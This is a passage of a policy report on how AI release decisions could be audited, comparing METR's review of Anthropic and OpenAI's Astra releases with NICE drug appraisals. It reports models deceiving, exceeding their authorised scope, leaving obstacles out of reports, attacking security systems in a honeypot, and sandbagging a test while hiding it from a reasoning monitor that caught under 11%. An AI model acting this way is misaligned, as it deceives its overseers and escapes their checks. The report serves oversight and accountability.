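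METR had much more access in the second round. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

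METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

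When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years of progress per year.

#### What Anthropic redacted

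Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic couldn't veto METR's conclusions but could remove non-public information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

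This is a plausible reason, since a recipe for faster progress could make the race more dangerous. But readers then have to trust METR, because outsiders can't dispute the assessment point by point the way White and colleagues disputed the ME/CFS guideline.

#### The August report

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling in the rate of progress.

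The public version of Anthropic's August report was more reassuring than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

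Anthropic's public wording was literally consistent with its best estimate, but it left out the doubt that mattered most to anyone watching the threshold. Admitting that doubt probably would not have helped a competitor. Only an outsider who had read both versions could have noticed the difference. The reviewer's decision to disclose it is also the best reply to Gyges, because a reviewer too close to Anthropic might well have kept quiet. But the two reviews appeared about three months after the reports they criticised, too late to influence the decisions those reports had justified.

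### Moving the decision outside the company

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord is voluntary and leaves the release decision with the companies, though it mentions possible future laws.

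The law that Amodei has since outlined would limit the pace of development and require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. Of the American proposals described here, this would do the most to take the decision away from companies.

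The White House, by contrast, has proposed a national policy that would avoid new regulatory bodies and override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. As of July, the proposal had not been enacted. The Democrats won the House of Representatives in November, and their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority.

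#### Expertise, speed and capture

Critics of outside control doubt that a government body would know enough, because much of the expertise is inside the companies and access doesn't make up for a lack of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made a similar point about embedded evaluators. NICE doesn't employ a specialist in every disease, but it can hire academics and question experts. An AI body could do the same if enough experts were free of ties to the companies, but at present there may not be enough.

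Speed is a more practical difficulty. METR needed eleven weeks for one question at one company, almost three times as long as OpenAI took between Astra's first announcement and its general release. Embedded evaluators could save some of that time because they don't have to wait for a finished model.

The third objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Companies could offer the regulator's staff better-paid jobs, supply most of its information and lobby the politicians who oversee it. Even NICE, which has strict rules for its committee members, had to apply a higher threshold after a trade agreement. A captured regulator could do harm by making a release look safer than it is, even if it were no more lenient than a company that judges itself. Gyges has a similar worry about METR. Public funding, published votes and a ban on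 staff moving straight to a developer would reduce the risk but not remove it.

### Whether anyone outside can stop a release now

In the United States, no outside body has to approve a new model before its release. The executive order of June 2026 applies only to developers who choose to take part. The UK's AI Security Institute can publish worrying results, but it can't block a release. An embedded evaluator can warn the company or, within confidentiality limits, the public.

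The European Union comes closest to giving a regulator control over deployment. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model in Europe, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026. Developers don't need permission to launch, so the Commission would usually act after people had started using the model.

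Regulators have removed an AI product on other grounds. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored the service after making changes. People in other countries could use ChatGPT throughout, so a ban in one country would not stop an attacker in another.

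## What a decision record must contain to be audited

Companies sometimes stop their own releases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that The Wall Street Journal had broken the news earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether a model stays within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reports what it has done.

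A decision record must let someone who took no part in the decision check whether it followed from the evidence and the company's own rules. An outside auditor of OpenAI's decision to withhold the model would know which two kinds of behaviour worried the company, but not how it measured them, what result would have been good enough, or who made the decision. Experts who spoke to the Science Media Centre also lacked information. Fazl Barez had to guess what OpenAI meant by staying within scope. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but said the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

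"Worse than its predecessor" could describe a tiny decline or a large one. One of OpenAI's tests of scope is a honeypot, in which a model given a very hard hacking task can cheat by attacking the security systems around it. GPT-6 Astra never tried this. If OpenAI used this test, GPT-6.1 Astra would have done worse whether it cheated in one of a thousand attempts or in half of them.

An auditor needs the version and settings of each test as well as its name and score. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported on 1 September that the model had pursued the honeypot in 56% of tests. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, put the share of cases in which the model exceeded its scope at 48%, and a later appendix to the system card gave 59.6%. The last figure comes from an updated version of the test at the highest reasoning setting, and the settings may have differed for the other two as well.

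OpenAI's reasons concerned the model's conduct, but its capability thresholds describe what a model is able to do, so a model doesn't cross one by lying more than the previous model. Conduct could still matter under the framework, because the safeguards for a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity must also prevent harm that the model causes on its own initiative, and OpenAI relies mainly on the model's alignment for that. Tom can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed this requirement, in which case releasing it would have breached the framework, or only fell short of a standard that Jain's team applies to products, in which case OpenAI could have released it anyway.

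### What OpenAI published about GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The card covers each tracked category, the safeguards and the threats OpenAI considered. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also disclosed that the model resisted jailbreaks less well at first, showed more signs of noticing tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for reporting some of this plainly but doubted that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

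On most alignment tests GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds like one of the two faults that led to GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation. Perhaps the fault was milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI could accept it in a model that stayed within its scope. But the highlights compare the new model only with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra, so readers can't tell from them whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

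If a company publishes a full account only when it releases a model, outsiders see only models that passed and can't easily tell what standard a model must meet. OpenAI published a card for GPT-6.1 Terra, a model of the same generation as GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)). Outsiders would have learned more about OpenAI's standards from a few pages on why GPT-6.1 Astra failed than from another card for a model that passed.

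The record of one outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra is much better, because it shows what the testers found, in which version, and what OpenAI did about it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It notes that every version with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the finding doesn't show that the flaw would have reached the public. However, SecureBio's public summary came out on 2 December, too late for anyone to object before the launch.

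### What NICE publishes

NICE publishes a record like this for every medicine it appraises in full, including those it rejects. Its website has the company's submission, the external academics' questions about it, the company's answers, the academics' critique, and statements from patients and doctors. The guidance includes a section on the committee's discussion, which gives the committee's view on each disputed point. After a consultation, NICE also publishes the comments and its replies.

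In the guidance on the lung medicine, the committee would explain how long it expected the benefit to last, and so why it settled on a gain of 1.0 QALYs, between the company's figure and the academics'. Someone who thinks the committee was too harsh would then know which assumption to dispute.

#### Grounds for appeal

The company, patient groups and doctors' organisations that took part can appeal before NICE publishes final guidance. They have to show at least one of these:

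- NICE failed to act fairly.
- NICE exceeded its powers.
- The recommendation is unreasonable in the light of the evidence NICE received.

It isn't enough to argue that another committee might have decided differently. All three grounds depend on the published record, because nobody can show that a recommendation is unreasonable without knowing the evidence and reasons behind it.

The most instructive successful challenge was Eisai's court case against NICE. In 2006 NICE restricted donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, to patients whose disease was moderately severe. Eisai, which held the UK licence, had received a copy of the economic model that it could read but not run. It asked for a working copy so that it could change the assumptions and see how the result changed. NICE refused, and its appeal panel found nothing unfair in that. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that the refusal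 was unfair. The ruling concerned the procedure, so it didn't establish that the restriction was wrong.

Most published assessments of AI risk don't let readers change the inputs and recalculate the result. For example, a reader who doubts Anthropic's rating of "very low" for a risk can disagree with the argument but can't recalculate the rating. Luca Righetti's bioterrorism model is an exception, because anyone can open it and substitute other numbers.

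#### Blacked-out prices and data

NICE's record also has large gaps. Companies usually require their discounts to stay secret, so NICE has to black out any figure that would reveal them. If NICE published that the lung medicine adds 1.0 QALYs and that the discount lowered its ratio from £40,000 to £28,000, anyone could work out that the company had cut its price by £12,000 per patient. NICE may therefore withhold the exact ratio, which is the number most relevant to its decision, and say only whether it is within the acceptable range. Companies also ask NICE to black out trial results not yet published.

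Critics object that taxpayers can't see what they pay and researchers can't reproduce the analysis. In 2019 the World Health Assembly urged governments to publish the net prices they pay for medicines, but Britain dissociated itself from the resolution. The usual defence is that companies offer bigger discounts when other countries can't demand the same. This may well be true, but outsiders then have to trust the committee on the most important number. They can at least read everything else, and the committee and the external academics have seen the figure.

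### What AI developers have to publish

SB 53, the California law that a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. They must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months by default. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

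The law doesn't require a developer to explain why the results justified the release. It also requires a public report only when a developer releases a model, so a developer that cancels a model doesn't have to publish one.

The European Union's code of practice requires more. A developer that signs it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with serious risks. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the developer made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. This is close to a full decision record. But the report goes to the regulator, and the developer has to publish at most a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

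#### Reporting a test so that others can check it

Neither set of rules prescribes in detail how to report a single evaluation to the public. STREAM tries to do this for chemical and biological tests. Researchers published the standard in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks developers to explain which threat a test relates to, how they graded the answers, how they drew out the model's best performance, how people did on the same test, and how the result affected their conclusions.

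Such details can change the result. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra got 38 of 60 questions right and refused or avoided answering 16. The threshold was 80%:

| How to treat the refusals | Score | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38/60 = 63% | No |
| Leave them out | 38/44 = 86% | Yes |
| Count them as right | 54/60 = 90% | Yes |

OpenAI published the first and third scores and explained why it relied on the third, so a reader can calculate the second. It also disclosed that it had replaced two of its tests for the Critical level in biology, and it reported Astra's results on the old tests one last time. Astra scored 0% on one, against a threshold of 30%, and 11% on the other, against a threshold of 90%. The change of tests is therefore not why Astra avoided a Critical rating.

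The cyber findings are harder to check. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into "a browser and an operating-system kernel", but not how many other targets it attacked or how often it failed. An auditor would want the number of targets because the Critical threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI has good reason to withhold the product names, but the number of targets would be of little use to an attacker.

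#### How published documents score

In an independent 2025 review, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate.

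The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, covers a much wider range of disclosures, including training data and computing power. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The researchers changed the questions and some of the companies between editions, so greater secrecy may explain only part of the drop.

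Both sets of scores predate the documents on Astra, and neither measures whether a company made good decisions. A company could earn a high mark for a well-written framework and then ignore it. Detecting this would require comparing the framework with the record of a particular release.

### Auditing what nobody can publish

Some details would help attackers, such as how Astra broke out of the browser, and others would help competitors. SB 53 lets companies redact information to protect security and trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The description is useful because readers should worry much more if a company removed its estimate of the risk than if it removed three ways to get around the filters.

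A trusted outsider can read the unredacted version and report whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion, as METR did at Anthropic. OpenAI has shown its detailed biological attack scenarios to selected third parties for similar reasons. Such a review is reassuring only if the outsider is free to report that the conclusion doesn't follow.

Some redactions can also be temporary. OpenAI is withholding the names of the products Astra attacked because some of the systems may still be unpatched. That reason will no longer apply once the makers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the updates. A method for making a virus more dangerous, however, might have to stay secret indefinitely. A developer could set a date for reviewing each temporary redaction.

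An auditor who arrives a year later also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the record. OpenAI revised the Astra system card on three dates in September, after the release. It corrected health scores distorted by a faulty set-up, removed a comparison chart it found confusing, and added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not prove the model reliable. Listing these changes in a public log was good practice, but to judge the release, Tom would need the information the decision-makers had before 3 September.

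A developer could use a cryptographic hash to show that a decision record hasn't been altered. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. On the day of the decision, the developer would add random data to the full record, so that nobody could work out its contents by testing guesses against the hash, and then publish only the hash. A court or regulator that later obtained the record could recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the decision, but not that the record was truthful or complete.

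### A worked record for the first Astra release

The table below applies the questions of the evidence-to-decision framework to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It combines the questions about cost and adds some about the decision itself. The answers come from the system card, the launch post, the announcement of 1 September and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). "Stated" means OpenAI gives an answer, "inferable" means a reader can work out at least a rough one, and "missing" means a reader can't do so from these documents.

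| Question | Answer in the public documents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI decide? | To release Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, with advanced cyber work reserved for a small group of testers | Stated |
| What were the alternatives? | OpenAI compares Astra's test results with those of its older models, but does not compare this release with a later or narrower one | Missing |
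| Is the problem a priority? | Yes. The worst cases include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to financial systems that costs billions | Stated |
| How large are the benefits? | Test scores and time savings, such as computer tasks that take about 47% less time than with GPT-5.6 Sol | Inferable |
| How large are the harms? | No probability or expected damage for any of the worst cases | Missing |
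| How certain is the evidence? | No overall rating, but OpenAI describes many weaknesses in the tests | Inferable |
| How do people value the outcomes? | Nothing on how the public would weigh faster work against a risk of cyberattacks | Missing |
| Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a judgement about risk alone | Missing |
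| What does it cost, and is it worth it? | Monitoring has a "significant compute cost", with no figure | Missing |
| Who gains and who loses? | Paying users gain first, and some defenders have to wait for the cyber tools. Victims of an attack need not be customers | Inferable |
| Would the people affected accept it? | No evidence | Missing |
| Is it feasible? | Yes. The safeguards were ready at launch, and OpenAI explains where its monitoring can't pause a conversation | Stated |
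| Who decided? | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The framework gives the final say to the chief executive or a delegate | Inferable |
| Did anyone disagree? | No votes or objections | Missing |
| What would end or narrow the release? | No conditions set in advance | Missing |

Three of the fifteen answers are stated, four can be inferred and eight are missing. OpenAI may have answered some of the missing ones in its internal Safeguards Report. Others may be missing because of the kind of question the framework is meant to answer, since OpenAI never undertook to show that Astra was good value. But the missing answers include the size of the harm and the conditions for withdrawing the model, which matter under any of the four views.

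The entry on certainty takes the most work to fill in. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these cases, whereas it caught nearly all such cases with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, though the institute had little time and didn't test whether Astra does so.

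This means a panel should rate the two capability findings differently, though it doesn't show that Astra underperformed on any real test. Astra can't have faked its successful attacks on a browser and an operating system, so the evidence that it can carry out such attacks deserves a high rating. The finding that it is below the Critical level in biology depends on low scores, which underperformance could also produce, so a low rating seems fair.

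OpenAI could fill in some of the missing entries without running another test. Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, and the system card gives a 95% confidence interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. The chance that at least one of five random prompts gets past the model is about 36% at the central estimate and about 46% at the lower bound. If the advisory group had required a refusal rate of 90%, Astra would have passed on the central estimate but failed on the cautious end of the interval, the end Germany's IQWiG uses for medicines. A complete record would state the required rate, which of the two figures the group used, and why the filters and restricted access made up for any shortfall.
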